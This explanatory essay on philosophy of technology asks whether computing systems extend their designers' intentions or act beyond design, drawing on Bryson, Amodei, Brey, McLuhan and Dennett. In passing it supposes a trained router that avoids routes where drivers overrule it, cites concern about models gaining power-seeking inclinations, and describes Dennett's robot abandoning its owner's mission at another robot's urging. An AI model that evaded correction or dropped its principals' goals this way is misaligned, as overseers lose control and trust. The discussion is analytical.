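# Whether computing systems are extensions of their designers' intentions or generate behaviour beyond design

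## The two positions and what "beyond design" can mean

The extension view and the beyond-design view are rival accounts of how a computing system's behaviour relates to the people who made it. On the extension view, a computer is a tool, and whatever it does extends its makers' or users' intentions, roughly as a crane extends a builder's intention to lift a beam. On the beyond-design view, some computing systems, chiefly those that learn, evolve or interact with one another, produce behaviour that nobody can attribute to anyone's design. Some of them may also produce lasting things, such as programs or conventions, that no person specified. People disagree about AI systems and software that changes as it runs, but hardly at all about pocket calculators.

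In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2010) gives perhaps the strongest short statement of the extension view. (By "slaves" she means servants that people own, and by "robot" any artificial system that turns perception into action in the real world, including digital assistants.) She argues that people determine a robot's goals and behaviour, either directly or by specifying its intelligence or how it will acquire that intelligence. All of these routes begin with deliberate human decisions, without which there would be no robots. On this view, a machine that learns is no counterexample, because somebody chose how it would learn. Robots extend human abilities and serve human goals, and the person who operates one is ordinarily responsible for any damage it does, as with any other tool.

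In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, makes the opposing case for trained models, AI systems whose behaviour comes from adjusting numerical weights on data rather than from hand-written rules. In ordinary software, he writes, a video game character speaks a line because a programmer wrote it in. The makers of a trained model instead choose its basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and its inner mechanisms grow out of these, somewhat as a plant grows along a trellis. When the model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it picks one word over another. For the same reason, its makers cannot reliably predict harmful actions they never intended, and they struggle to rule them out.

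Bryson and Amodei agree on most of the facts. She grants that people often shape a machine's behaviour only indirectly, and he grants that people set the conditions under which a model develops. They disagree about what follows from these facts. If a human decision lies behind every robot, then somebody caused each robot to exist, but did not necessarily intend everything it does. Amodei's point about prediction does not settle the matter the other way, because people can be responsible for a choice whose outcome they cannot predict, as a gambler is for a bet on dice.

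The choice between the two positions matters for assigning blame and credit. The European Union's new product liability directive, as the European Parliament summarises it, extends the definition of "product" to software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It judges a product defective by the safety that people may expect, which can differ considerably from what the maker intended. On credit, US patent guidance seems to draw on both positions. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) describes AI systems as "instruments used by human inventors", on a par with laboratory equipment. But it also requires an inventor to have a specific and settled idea of the solution, not just a general goal or research plan. Someone who gives an AI system a goal and gets back a finished device may therefore not qualify as its inventor, even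 though the system counts as an instrument.

If everything a system does extends somebody's intention, its makers can secure good behaviour by stating good intentions carefully. If some of its behaviour does not, they must also examine the system itself, which is why Amodei wants better methods for looking inside models.

### Programs, specifications and intentions

Suppose a software company writes a program that plans routes for delivery vans. A program is a set of instructions for a computer, and a rule is an instruction of the form "whenever this condition holds, do that". The designer is whoever specifies a system's rules, parts or training, here the software company. The user is whoever runs the system, here a dispatcher at a delivery firm who types in the day's addresses.

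A specification states what the program has to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes a series of levels, from intention through specification, algorithm (the step-by-step procedure), source code and machine code to physical execution. For the router, the intention is to deliver every parcel with as little driving as possible. The specification might be to find the shortest route that visits every address and returns to the depot, using only ground that the map marks as passable. The algorithm is a method of searching for such a route, and the code puts that method into a language that a machine can run.

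Each level supplies a standard for the one below it. A computer malfunctions when it departs from its program, and a program has a bug when it departs from its specification. A program is called correct if it complies with its specification. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a specification can also be wrong, because it fails to capture what clients and users intended. Checking the code against the specification will not reveal that kind of error.

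Such errors are easy to make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* describes the standard engineering picture, in which designers translate a client's wishes into functional requirements and then translate those into design specifications. The first translation is needed because customers usually focus on one or two features and cannot articulate everything those features depend on. For example, a dispatcher might ask for short routes without thinking to ask that the vans keep off the railway line.

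A program can be deterministic even if its designer can't predict what it will do. *Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a world as deterministic if, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes everything that comes after. In a corresponding sense, a program is deterministic if the same instructions, starting state and input always produce the same run. According to the same entry, determinism and predictability have no logical connection for human beings and other finite agents. A process can have a fixed outcome that nobody is able to predict, and a process without a fixed outcome can be highly predictable. If the router is deterministic, tomorrow's addresses and the map settle tomorrow's route, but the dispatcher still has to run it to find out what the route is.

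Intention here means an aim together with the means one accepts for reaching it. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans of action, and he distinguishes the effects a person intends from those the person merely expects. Ethicists use much the same distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the principle that it is sometimes permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The dispatcher expects that short routes will bring noise to some narrow residential lanes. She foresees the noise but doesn't intend it, because her plan would succeed just as well with silent vans.

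Plans leave details open because nobody who wants parcels delivered has a preference about every turn on the route. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, reviewed 198 papers, mostly on interactive AI systems, and distinguished several ways in which a request can leave a detail open. The person may be indifferent, so any reasonable choice will do. They may have a definite answer in mind but not have conveyed it. Or they may not have an answer yet, but would accept some options and reject others on seeing them. The system has to act in each case, and the cases can look identical from the outside.

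### Five senses, and a parcel router

Behaviour can go beyond design in at least five senses:

1. The designer did not foresee it.
2. Nobody could have worked it out without running the system.
3. It was unintended: neither an aim of the designer nor a means the designer would accept.
4. It serves the system's own ends, that is, goals that nobody can trace to the goals of any designer or user.
5. It consists of an undesigned entity, a lasting pattern, program or convention inside the system that nobody specified.

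The routing program returns a route four kilometres shorter than the one the drivers have used for years. Nobody at either company had foreseen this route, but the designer and the dispatcher both wanted the shortest drive over public roads and did not care which roads it used, so any route that fits that description fits their intention.

A strict reader may object that people cannot intend what never crossed their minds. The objection has some force, since the designer intended the shortest permitted route, whatever it turned out to be, but had no intention about crossing the river twice. Whether the route counts as the designer's can therefore depend on the purpose of the question. The general description seems to be enough for deciding whether the program did what people wanted. It may not be enough for giving the designer credit, because by the USPTO standard for inventions, the designer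 had a general goal but lacked the particular solution.

With three stops there are only six possible orders, and a designer could compare them by hand. With *n* stops there are *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 orders. For twenty stops that is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and a machine that checked a billion every second would need some 77 years. Good routing programs avoid checking them all, but no unaided person can match them before the van has to leave. Even so, a competitor's program would probably find the same route by another method, so running this particular system is probably not the only way to find it. Weak emergence, as philosophers call it, is a stricter condition, under which the only way to derive a system's large-scale behaviour from its local rules is to simulate it step by step. The router does not obviously meet it. The example does show that a designer may fail to foresee a result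 either because they did not try hard enough or because no unaided person could have worked it out.

On Tuesday the program sends a van across a timber merchant's private yard. The map shows a passable strip of tarmac there, crossing it saves six hundred metres, and nobody wrote a rule against using private land. The computer followed every instruction, so it did not malfunction, and the program met its specification, so it had no bug. The behaviour is still unintended, because trespass was not the aim and neither company would accept it as a means. The specification failed to capture the intention, and the machine had no part in that mistake.

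How that mistake came about makes some difference to the extension view. If the designer assumed that vans keep to public roads and never said so, she had an intention, and the program carried out a defective statement of it. If she had never thought about yards and would reject the route only on seeing it, it is less clear that she had a complete intention for the machine to extend or distort. A defender of the extension view can reply that her general respect for other people's property covers yards she never considered, just as her general wish for short routes covered the river crossing. That seems fair, but it makes what a designer intends depend on what she would accept if asked, and other people might answer differently. A dispatcher who had the merchant's permission, for example, would call Tuesday's route a good one.

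Neither route serves the program's own ends. It has a goal only in the sense that the designer programmed it to reduce total distance, and crossing the yard does that. To go beyond design in the fourth sense, the program would need ends of its own. A later version, now a trained model, might avoid any route on which drivers tend to overrule it, even when this makes drives longer and nobody asked for it. Some writers hold that a machine's only intentions are its programmer's, which would exclude this case from the start. Ram and colleagues allow that a system may pursue goals of its own, though they confine their review to systems that act on a user's intent. Anyone defending the extension view here has to trace the new goal back to a person. Perhaps the training counted every overruled route as a failure, and the new goal is a distorted copy of the designer's old one. Whether the goal can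 be traced back in this way has to be checked case by case.

The last sense requires more than one van. Suppose forty vans run the program and share their travel times, and after some months they all circle the market square clockwise, though no rule mentions the square. Early on, by chance, a few more vans went clockwise than the other way. They met less oncoming traffic and made better time, so the program sent more vans clockwise. The convention continues even after the firm has replaced every van. It resembles, on a small scale, the self-copying programs that artificial-life researchers have seen arise without anyone writing them. The dispatcher may be delighted with it. An undesigned entity can serve the designer's aims, so something can be beyond design in the fifth sense without being beyond design in the third.

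Much of the dispute comes from conflating these senses. Amodei's remarks on prediction concern behaviour that designers did not foresee and perhaps could not have foreseen. A defender of the extension view can accept all of them, since a tool's owner need not know the result beforehand; people use routing programs because they do not know the best route. Amodei also suggests that training might give a model an inclination to seek power. That is a claim about a system having its own ends, and it needs separate evidence of a goal that nobody can trace to what the designers or users wanted. Bryson is asking where robots come from and who should answer for them. Someone on the beyond-design side can agree with her about both and still say, correctly, that nobody intended the van to be in the timber yard.

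## Technology as an extension of human faculties and intentions

Bryson's description of robots as extending human abilities draws on an idea that Lawson (2017), in *Technology and the Extension of Human Capabilities*, traces back at least to Aristotle. Lawson counts a theory as an extension theory if it treats artefacts as extending the human organism by replicating, amplifying or supplementing its faculties or capabilities. Extension theorists disagree about what a tool extends. Some say it extends the organs of the body, others the body as a person feels it from the inside, others the person's intentions, and others the range of things the person can do. Only a theory about intentions would directly support the extension view of computing, and theories of that kind are the hardest to make sense of.

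### Organs, faculties and intentions

The German philosopher Ernst Kapp worked out the first detailed version of this idea in *Grundlinien einer Philosophie der Technik* (1877). *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties* (Brey, 2000) describes it as the first book to present itself as a philosophy of technology. Kapp held that people unconsciously transfer the form, function and proportions of their own organs to the things they make. A bent finger becomes a hook, the hollow of a hand becomes a bowl, and the arm and hand together become a rake, an oar or a shovel. An English extract, *Selections from Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* (Kapp, 2018), includes a figure that pairs an American axe with a human arm. Kapp treated large systems in the same way, comparing telegraph cables to nerves and railways to blood vessels.

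Kapp's theory, the oldest systematic account of technology as an extension of human faculties, fits badly with the idea that a machine carries out its maker's intention, because it allows for makers who don't know what they have put into a machine. The builders of the telegraph did not set out to copy the nervous system, and on Kapp's account people often notice such parallels only afterwards.

Brey objects that fishing nets, books, lighters, telephones and aeroplanes do not clearly resemble any organ. He admits that one could compare a net to webbed fingers, but replies that anything resembles anything else in some respect, and he thinks it evident that organs hardly inspired these inventions. Kapp might answer that an unconscious source need not be evident to anyone, including the inventor. That answer would protect Kapp's theory from the objection but make it almost impossible to test.

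The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan kept the claim about function but dropped the one about form. *Understanding Media* (McLuhan, 1964) treats technologies as amplifying what the body and mind already do, mainly to gain power and speed. Knives do the work of nails and teeth, clothing does the work of skin, and radio extends hearing over long distances. He thought electric technology had extended the central nervous system around the planet, and that the final phase of extension would be the technological simulation of consciousness. He expected people to be able to program consciousness so that entertainment could not numb or distract it.

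McLuhan wrote that even a conscious computer would be an extension of our consciousness, as a telescope is of our eyes, or as "a ventriloquist's dummy is an extension of the ventriloquist". This reasoning is circular. A telescope sees nothing by itself and a dummy has no thoughts, so we cannot infer from either whether a machine that had experiences would also have aims of its own.

Brey's counterexamples to McLuhan are artefacts that do things no human organ does. Electric lamps give light, and no part of the human body gives even a modest amount. Explosives, electromagnets and roads raise the same difficulty, as do ionisers, which give atoms an electric charge. A defender of McLuhan could say that ionisers and hands both "transform matter", but, as Brey says, the claim that artefacts copy organs becomes hollow when the similarity is that abstract.

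Another group of philosophers, including Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Don Ihde, looked at how tools feel in use. In Brey's summary, a blind man who has learned to use a cane no longer attends to it but perceives the pavement through it, much as he would through his fingertips. This describes canes and telescopes well, but it does not fit a roof, and it fits a computer running in another city even less.

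In *Hand's End*, the philosopher David Rothenberg (1993) presents the tool as humanity extended. On Brey's reading, he holds that artefacts primarily carry our intentions, which normally stay inside us, and only secondarily extend our faculties. Rothenberg also holds that technology can extend only the faculties we understand mechanically, which excludes judgement, morality and what he calls the sense of place.

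Trained models put this limit in doubt. They can now summarise documents, which takes some judgement, although nobody has a full mechanical account of how people do it.

### Brey's Extension Thesis

Brey thinks Rothenberg was close to the truth but struggles to make sense of the idea that a tool could extend an intention. People can form an intention, carry it out or give it up, but it isn't clear what it would mean for a tool to make an intention longer or stronger. Brey imagines a person standing under a tree that nobody can climb, with an apple hanging ten feet up. A ladder would give this person a way to get the apple without changing the intention to have it.

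Brey therefore applies the word "extend" to the means rather than the intention. His Extension Thesis is that all artefacts "extend the set of naturally given means" by which people realise their intentions. These means are the faculties of the human body and mind, and by artefacts he means tools, machines, utensils and built structures that people have made. The thesis does not require an artefact to resemble an organ in form or function, so lamps and explosives are no longer counterexamples. He calls an artefact a complementary extension if it adds an ability that people lack, as a magnet does, and an amplificatory one if it strengthens or takes over an ability they have.

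Brey later decided that the thesis was true but incomplete. In *Theorizing Technology and Its Role in Crime and Law Enforcement*, Brey (2017) points out that people nearly always have more to work with than their own faculties, because their surroundings contain stones, plants, other people and earlier artefacts. How much a new device adds depends on what is already available and what its owner wants to do.

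The thesis has no obvious counterexamples, but it comes close to being true by definition. Anything outside my body that helps me carry out an intention either strengthens an ability I had or gives me one I lacked, and Brey counts both as extension. He accepts that the same goes for a stick from the woods, a trained animal or an employee. In one of his examples, a landlord who cannot work out how much rice to plant hires an expert, who extends his mental abilities by doing the calculation, and then hires planters, who extend his physical ones. Because the thesis covers all these cases, we learn very little from it about technology in particular.

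Clive Lawson tries to distinguish technology from other things people make. In *Technology and the extension of human capabilities* (2010), he starts from the fact that people make paintings, jewellery, toys and passports but do not usually think of them as technical objects. He had already proposed a test in *An Ontology of Technology* (2008), which is that technical activity harnesses the intrinsic causal powers of material objects to extend human capabilities. A photocopier makes copies because of how its parts fit together, whereas a passport gets its bearer across a border only because officials and states recognise it. A toy may teach a child a skill that outlasts the toy, but the capability a technical object provides is lost with the object, at least until somebody finds a replacement.

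Computers are hard to classify with this test. A server's circuits switch because of their physical structure, but its output counts as an invoice only because people treat it as one. Brey says much the same about text editors, which would only move squiggles around if people had not agreed that the squiggles are words. Lawson accepts that some cases will be borderline, and much software seems to be among them.

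### A saw, a calculator and an unattended server

A saw is a harder case for extension theories than it might look. Brey points out that it does not amplify the arm, because a bare arm cannot saw at all, though the saw works only with an arm behind it. It gives the carpenter a new ability, which she loses when she puts the saw down, as Lawson's test requires. The saw serves her intention, since she wants a shorter plank and the blade moves only while she pushes it. If it slips and cuts her thumb, it is still an extension of her means, but nobody intended the cut.

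A pocket calculator takes over part of the user's work. Someone who types in 4,817 × 362 doesn't know that the answer is 1,743,754, and the manufacturer almost certainly never considered that sum. In Brey's view, the user and the calculator form a single system that does the calculation, because the user has to know which operations to perform and in what order, and relies on the calculator to perform them. The result, like the router's shorter route, is unforeseen but still what the user intended.

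Suppose the delivery firm leaves its routing program running on a server. Overnight the server collects orders, plans the morning's routes and texts customers while everyone at the firm is asleep, so nobody is doing anything for it to extend. According to Brey, Rothenberg has a category for machines that stand apart from us, such as waterwheels and irrigation ditches, and says they extend "our struggle to survive". That may also be true of the server, but it's far too general to explain why the server texted a particular customer at four in the morning.

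Brey takes a better answer from the sociologist Bruno Latour. A hotel-keeper wants her front door kept shut. She can shut it herself, try to discipline her guests, appoint a porter or install a mechanical door closer. The guests, the porter and the door closer are all extensions of her, and for her purposes it doesn't matter which of them are human. The door closer presumably goes on working while she sleeps. To be an extension of her, it seems to need only her standing wish that the door be shut, which she can have without doing or thinking anything at the time.

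The firm's server fits this pattern, except that perhaps no single employee has the relevant wish. Brey's later paper deals with this by treating an organisation as an agent with its own intentions and objectives, which its computer network serves. This seems reasonable for a firm with a policy on deliveries, but it stretches the word "intention", because a policy can remain in force after everyone who understood it has left.

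Brey (2005), in *The Epistemology and Ontology of Human-Computer Interaction*, considers how computers in particular extend thinking, and he distinguishes three roles:

- As a replacement for human thinking, a computer produces its own plans and solutions without human intervention.
- As a supplement, it works by itself on tedious or error-prone tasks, while people take responsibility for the overall structure and goals.
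- As an enhancement, it works together with a person, as when a spelling checker proposes corrections and the writer decides whether to accept them.

The overnight server is mostly a supplement. Brey wrote in 2005 that nobody had fully realised the idea of the computer as a replacement. AI agents, programs that take many steps towards a goal with little supervision, now come much closer to it. The person who sets an agent to work may still choose the goal. But the more of the planning the agent does, the less of its behaviour that person has specified, and the less informative it is to say that the agent extends an intention.

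Suppose next that the firm goes bankrupt, having paid for the server two years in advance. Nobody remembers to switch the server off, so every night it plans routes for vans that a liquidator has sold. Rothenberg could say that the server still carries the firm's intention, much as a will carries the wishes of someone who has died. The comparison has some merit, but a will has executors, who can ask what the dead person would have wanted. The server just follows its instructions, and nobody remains at the firm to accept or reject the means it uses.

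Under Brey's thesis, it is hard to say whose means the server now extends. His later paper allows that an artefact can simply be an object in a person's surroundings that serves none of that person's ends but may help or harm them. The server is such an object for the customers who keep getting texts. Lawson makes the related point that if human societies disappeared, a hammer's wood and metal would remain, but it would no longer be a hammer, because being a hammer depends partly on a relation to users. By the same reasoning, the abandoned server has stopped being an extension of the firm, although its program and behaviour have not changed.

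### The maker's intention or the user's

Rothenberg starts with the maker, writing that "when we make something, we thrust our intentions upon the world". Brey starts by assuming that an artefact serves its user, then admits that this is a simplification. Seat belts protect drivers from injury, but they also protect insurers from financial loss. Jeans cover the wearer, and their logo advertises the manufacturer. In his later paper, Brey explains that an artefact can further the intentions of people who do not use it, such as the insurer and the manufacturer, because they have taken steps beforehand to make sure that it does.

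The people involved may also want incompatible things. A free map application may help a driver find a street while sending her movements to its maker, which she would forbid if she knew. McLuhan worried about such arrangements, asking "Who owns your extended eyes?" and warning against leasing our senses and nerves to private interests. The application does extend human intention, but saying so is unhelpful unless we specify whose. Brey writes that designers and users both assign purposes to artefacts. Philosophers of technology use the term "designer fallacy" for the assumption that the designer's purpose always takes precedence.

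Under the extension view, the intentions being extended can be either the makers' or the users'. This makes the view easier to defend, because a defender who searches widely enough will usually find somebody whose purposes the behaviour serves, even if the program's user hates it or its maker is appalled. But the fact that a person benefits from the behaviour doesn't show that it carried out that person's intention. The person must also have done something to bring it about, as in Brey's examples of the insurer and the manufacturer.

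Rothenberg concedes, as Brey reports, that artefacts change our intentions and generate new ones, as well as helping us act on the ones we have. New means give people new priorities and make them notice new shortcomings, so they make more artefacts to deal with those. He thinks hand tools usually let us act on our intentions naturally and effortlessly, while roads and buildings create an order of their own and may take away some of our autonomy.

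After using the routing program for a year, the dispatcher might start offering customers one-hour delivery slots, which had never occurred to her when she planned routes on paper. The program would then serve an intention she would not have formed without it. This would not give the program ends of its own, because the wish to offer the slots would be hers. But the example shows that people do not always form their intentions first and then build tools to carry them out. It also answers the common complaint that extension theories treat technology as a neutral means to goals people already have, since Rothenberg's theory does not treat it that way.

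### What the thesis rules out

Brey's thesis that technical artefacts extend people's means rules out very little. It seems to exclude an artefact that adds nothing to anyone's means, and such artefacts may exist. A failed perpetual motion machine is still a machine, but it will never help anybody do anything. Brey suggests that being designed to extend people's means distinguishes technical artefacts from natural objects, so he could reply that the machine's inventor meant it to do this. But then the thesis would be about what people hope artefacts will do.

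Brey's claim is compatible with both unforeseen and unintended behaviour. A calculator extends its user's means whether or not anybody could have worked out the answer in another way. The claim is about artefacts, and it does not imply that everything an artefact does realises an intention, as the carpenter's thumb shows. The van in the timber merchant's yard is the same sort of case, because the routing program was extending the dispatcher's means of planning deliveries even that day.

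More surprisingly, the thesis is compatible with a machine that has its own goals. The landlord's rice planters are extensions of his physical abilities, yet they work for their own reasons, such as wages, and may dislike him. If people with their own goals can be extensions of someone else, calling an AI system an extension does not show that it lacks its own goals.

Undesigned entities mostly fall outside the thesis, because Brey applies it to things that people have made. Nobody made, for example, the convention by which forty vans circle a market square clockwise. Lawson notes that English speakers maintain the language's grammar without intending to, and he thinks the use of technology has similar effects. Somebody who takes a phone call on a train also helps to maintain or change the rules of politeness there. Brey concedes that computers which simulate environments may be less an extension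 of ourselves than "an extension of our world". Users explore these environments and respond to what they find, and his account doesn't require a designer to have planned all of it.

The extension view of computing must therefore add to Brey's thesis the premise that whatever a computing system does carries out the intention of someone who made or used it. Arthur Samuel, an early machine learning researcher, defended a similar claim when he argued that a machine's apparent intentions are only those of its programmer. Among the extension theorists, Rothenberg comes closest to the premise, but a theory that artefacts carry our intentions still has to explain the cut thumb and the van in the yard.

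## Whether a designer's intention fixes what an artefact is for

An artefact's function, as philosophers use the term, is what it is supposed to do. A program that sends a delivery van through a private yard has gone wrong only if it has a function. An artefact keeps its function even when it fails to perform it, so a blunt saw is still for cutting wood. Only some of an artefact's effects are part of its function. The server that plans the delivery routes also warms the room, but it would not be faulty if it ran cool. If the designer's intention alone decides which effects are part of the function, then a machine's purposes come only from its designer. That would be much of the case for the extension view.

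### Makers, users and the reasons for copying

On one view, an artefact's function is the purpose its maker meant it to serve. Where one person designs a thing and another builds it, "maker" usually means the designer, so anyone who wants to know what a microwave oven is for can ask the engineers who designed it. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, calls this view intentionalism and describes it as the dominant one in the philosophical literature on function, where that literature discusses artefacts at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* describes a broader version by the philosopher Karen Neander, on which an object has a function if somebody chooses it believing or hoping that it will have a certain effect. On this version, a woman who hammers in a nail with the heel of her shoe gives the heel a function the shoemaker did not intend.

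Intentionalism easily explains what failed inventions are for. The first attempt at a new kind of can opener is for opening cans, even if it has never opened one, because its inventor intended it to. Intentionalists can also define a malfunction simply, as a mismatch between what a device does and what somebody intended it to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think this is the only way to define it.

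The view that a designer's intention fixes what an artefact is for has two main rivals. On a use-based account, an artefact is for whatever people use it for. On a historical account, which Ruth Millikan worked out for both organisms and artefacts, it is for whatever effect led people to keep copying earlier artefacts of its kind. Hearts are for pumping blood because animals whose hearts pumped blood left descendants with hearts, and Millikan thinks something similar is true of hammers.

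Suppose a foundry casts heavy flat irons for pressing clothes. When electric irons arrive, customers start buying the old kind to hold doors open. The foundry's owner still intends every iron for pressing clothes, but he keeps casting this model only because it sells, and it sells only because it holds doors well. Forty years later, nobody presses clothes with the foundry's irons. According to an intentionalist, the irons are still for pressing clothes, and one with a rough base is defective however well it holds a door. On a use-based account, each iron became a doorstop as soon as a customer used it as one. On a historical account, what an iron is for depends on why earlier ones were copied, so the irons were for pressing clothes when the change began and gradually became doorstops as the foundry cast new ones because the old ones had held doors.

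The view that an artefact is for whatever people currently use it for seems the weakest. Paul Bloom, a psychologist cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says we would not want to class flat irons as doorstops even if every iron were holding a door open. Eaton wants an account of function to distinguish a passing use from what a thing is supposed to do, and an account based on current use cannot do this.

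Eaton prefers the historical account to intentionalism. One of Eaton's two objections to intentionalism is that a maker's goals could enter a lifeless object only by something like magic. This seems unfair, because an intentionalist need not think that anything enters the object. For example, a vase can be a birthday present without containing the giver's wishes.

The other objection is that many artefacts began as accidents. Teflon came from a failed attempt to make a refrigerant, and synthetic dye from a failed attempt to make a malaria treatment. Frank Epperson made the first popsicle by accident when he left a fruit drink with a stick in it outside on a freezing night. In each case somebody noticed what the accidental product could do and decided to make more of it. These cases show that a function need not begin with a plan, but an intentionalist can reply that whoever made the second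 popsicle knew what it was for.

The historical account has trouble explaining the function of a new kind of artefact. The first can opener of a new kind has no ancestors, so it has no history of being copied for what it does. Millikan's solution is that intentions have a function of their own, which is to bring about whatever they are intentions to do, and that the new can opener takes its function from the inventor's intention. This works, but it makes function depend on the designer's intention again. The account also has trouble with fertility charms. People have copied them for centuries, and their function seems to be to ensure fertility, but no charm has ever done so, so success cannot be why people kept copying them.

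Beth Preston, whose account of function relies on intentions as little as possible, argues that makers get their intentions from the same process that gives artefacts their functions. Potters intend to make plates because they live among people who already have plates. If she is right, a maker's intention is partly a result of earlier artefacts, but that does not make it someone else's intention.

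No account of what an artefact is for covers every case. The designer's intentions seem indispensable for a new device, but they matter less once people have copied and used it for a long time. AI systems complicate this because people keep retraining them. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) classifies an AI system by the technical capability its designers built it to have, such as predicting credit risk. He adds, however, that what counts as working correctly depends on the setting where people use it.

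### The designer fallacy

Ihde (2008), in *The Designer Fallacy and Technological Imagination*, argues against the belief that "a designer can design into a technology, its purposes and uses". He calls this the designer fallacy, after the "intentional fallacy", literary critics' term for the mistake of treating an author's intention as deciding what a text means.

Two of Ihde's standard examples are the typewriter and the telephone. He says inventors first developed them as aids for people who had trouble seeing or hearing, and offices and households later found much wider uses for them. The typewriter fits this account well, since an Italian inventor built one of the earliest machines so that a blind countess could write letters. The telephone is a weaker example, because although Alexander Graham Bell's work with deaf people contributed to it, he patented it in 1876 as an improvement in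 telegraphy. Thomas Edison's phonograph is perhaps a clearer case, because he wrote down what he thought it was for. His 1878 list put letter writing and dictation first, and music fourth.

These cases count against the view that a designer can settle in advance what people will use a device for, and they make it odd to insist that a record player is really a dictation machine. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) imagines a craftsman who tries to make a pocket watch but produces something useless as a watch and superb as a paperweight. Dennett thinks that what an object does well is usually a more reliable guide to its function than what its maker intended, though one can still insist that this object is a watch. The designer still has a good deal of influence, because his design determines what the object can do well and rules out some uses entirely.

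The designer fallacy is much less informative about an artefact's behaviour than about its purpose. The typewriter's function changed, but its mechanism stayed the same. In an office, as for a blind letter writer, pressing a key prints the letter its maker assigned to that key. In the case of the van in the timber yard, the routing program did something nobody wanted, although its purpose was still to plan deliveries. People supplied the new purpose in all the historical cases. An extension theorist who credits only makers must therefore concede the point, but one who credits makers or users, as Brey does, can accept every example.

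McCormack, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Poet*, apply the designer fallacy to a device they built, on which people arrange magnetic words into a short poem and a language model replies. They write that the model has no discernible intent of its own, and that each reply is a statistical accumulation of the intentions of everyone whose writing was in the training data. The relevant intentions would then include those of all these writers, as well as those of the device's makers and users. But someone who posted a sonnet online fifteen years earlier had no intention about a reply to somebody else's magnetic poem, and combining what many such people meant to say does not produce an intention to give that reply.

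### The argument from derived purpose

An extension theorist can let users assign functions and still argue that machines have no purposes of their own:

1. Somebody gave the machine every purpose it has.
2. A purpose that somebody gives to a thing remains the giver's.
3. The machine therefore has no purposes of its own.

The phrase "remains the giver's" is ambiguous. If it means only that the purpose came from the giver, it is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A woman who took up the cello because her father insisted may play at forty because she loves it, and the purpose is then her own even though he gave it to her. If it means that the giver still decides what the purpose is and whether the machine has met it, the conclusion follows, but someone has to show that this is true of every machine.

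The usual support for this stronger reading is the philosopher John Searle's distinction between original and derived intentionality. Intentionality here means being about something, as a thought about Lisbon and a map of Lisbon both are, rather than intending to do something. A map is about Lisbon only because people draw and use it that way, so its intentionality derives from theirs. Searle holds that a person's thoughts are about things without anyone having to interpret them, so their intentionality is original. If a machine's internal states are like the map, then what they represent depends on us, and presumably so does any goal they represent.

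Dennett rejects the distinction but grants that it is very natural. A printed encyclopedia contains information only because people made it to be consulted. A computer that uses the same text to answer typed questions is still a tool, even if a naive user feels that there is somebody inside, and its goal of answering correctly is borrowed from us. A chess program that has the goal of winning, and may even hide its plans, still seems to be our toy. Dennett calls this a persuasive theme rather than an argument. He also quotes Saul Kripke, who held that the same event in a machine may or may not be a malfunction depending on what the designer wanted, so whether a machine has malfunctioned is not a fact about it as a physical object.

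### The coin machine and the survival robot

Dennett starts with the coin tester in an American drinks machine. A quarter puts the device into a physical state he calls Q, and the device accepts the coin. Worthless metal discs of the right kind also put it into Q. We call that a mistake only because the people who designed, bought and used the device wanted it to detect quarters alone.

Now suppose someone ships the device to Panama. Standard vending machines cannot tell the quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. In Panama, accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake, although nothing inside the device has changed. For Dennett, this depends on how the device came to be used there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise picked it because it could detect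 quarter-balboas, then it was correct the first time it accepted one. If it arrived by mistake, accepting one meant nothing until somebody noticed that the device was useful and put it to work.

Searle could agree with all of this, as Dennett knows. The machine no longer has the purpose its American manufacturer gave it, but its new purpose still comes from a person, now a Panamanian. The example threatens the argument only if people are in the same position as the coin machine. Searle and his allies think there is always a fact about what a person really means, however others interpret it. Dennett thinks people are just more sophisticated coin machines, and he imagines a robot to make this easier to believe.

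Suppose a woman wants to see the twenty-fifth century, and can do so only by lying unconscious in a capsule that will wake her in 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for some four hundred years, and she cannot count on her descendants to provide them. Because a fixed building might be demolished to make way for a motorway, she builds a giant robot and has the capsule installed inside. The robot has to find energy, move away from danger, make plans and decide when to cooperate with other people's robots, which may be competing for the same fuel and water. Since she will be asleep, she has to leave all the detailed decisions to it. It will form subsidiary goals, the kind Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel disagreed about in 1960, and some of these may take a century to carry out. It may even act against her interests, for example if another robot convinces it to give up its mission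 and serve a different one.

According to the argument from derived purpose, every goal this robot has is really its owner's. That is plausible while the robot looks for fuel, but much less so after it abandons her, because it is then working against the only purpose she gave it. A defender could say that the robot's purpose now comes from the other robot's owner. But the other robot may have strayed from its own owner's plans, so perhaps nobody wanted the new mission. A defender could also say that the robot has broken down. But if abandoning a given purpose is always a breakdown, then the cellist breaks down when she quits to become a dentist.

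### Genes and human purposes

Dennett then points out that his story is a version of one the biologist Richard Dawkins had already told about people. Dawkins described organisms as "survival machines" for their genes. Like the sleeping woman, genes cannot act quickly or intelligently in their own interests, so bodies with brains do it for them. Our interests can differ from those of our genes, as when someone uses contraception, yet we would not exist if earlier bodies had not passed those genes on.

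If a robot's goals cannot be its own because they come from its owner, then ours cannot be our own because they come from our genes. Most people would rather drop the premise that a purpose still belongs to whoever or whatever gave it. Dennett thinks that neither people nor robots have original intentionality, and that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper. We can call our own intentionality real, but it is still derived, just as the robot's is.

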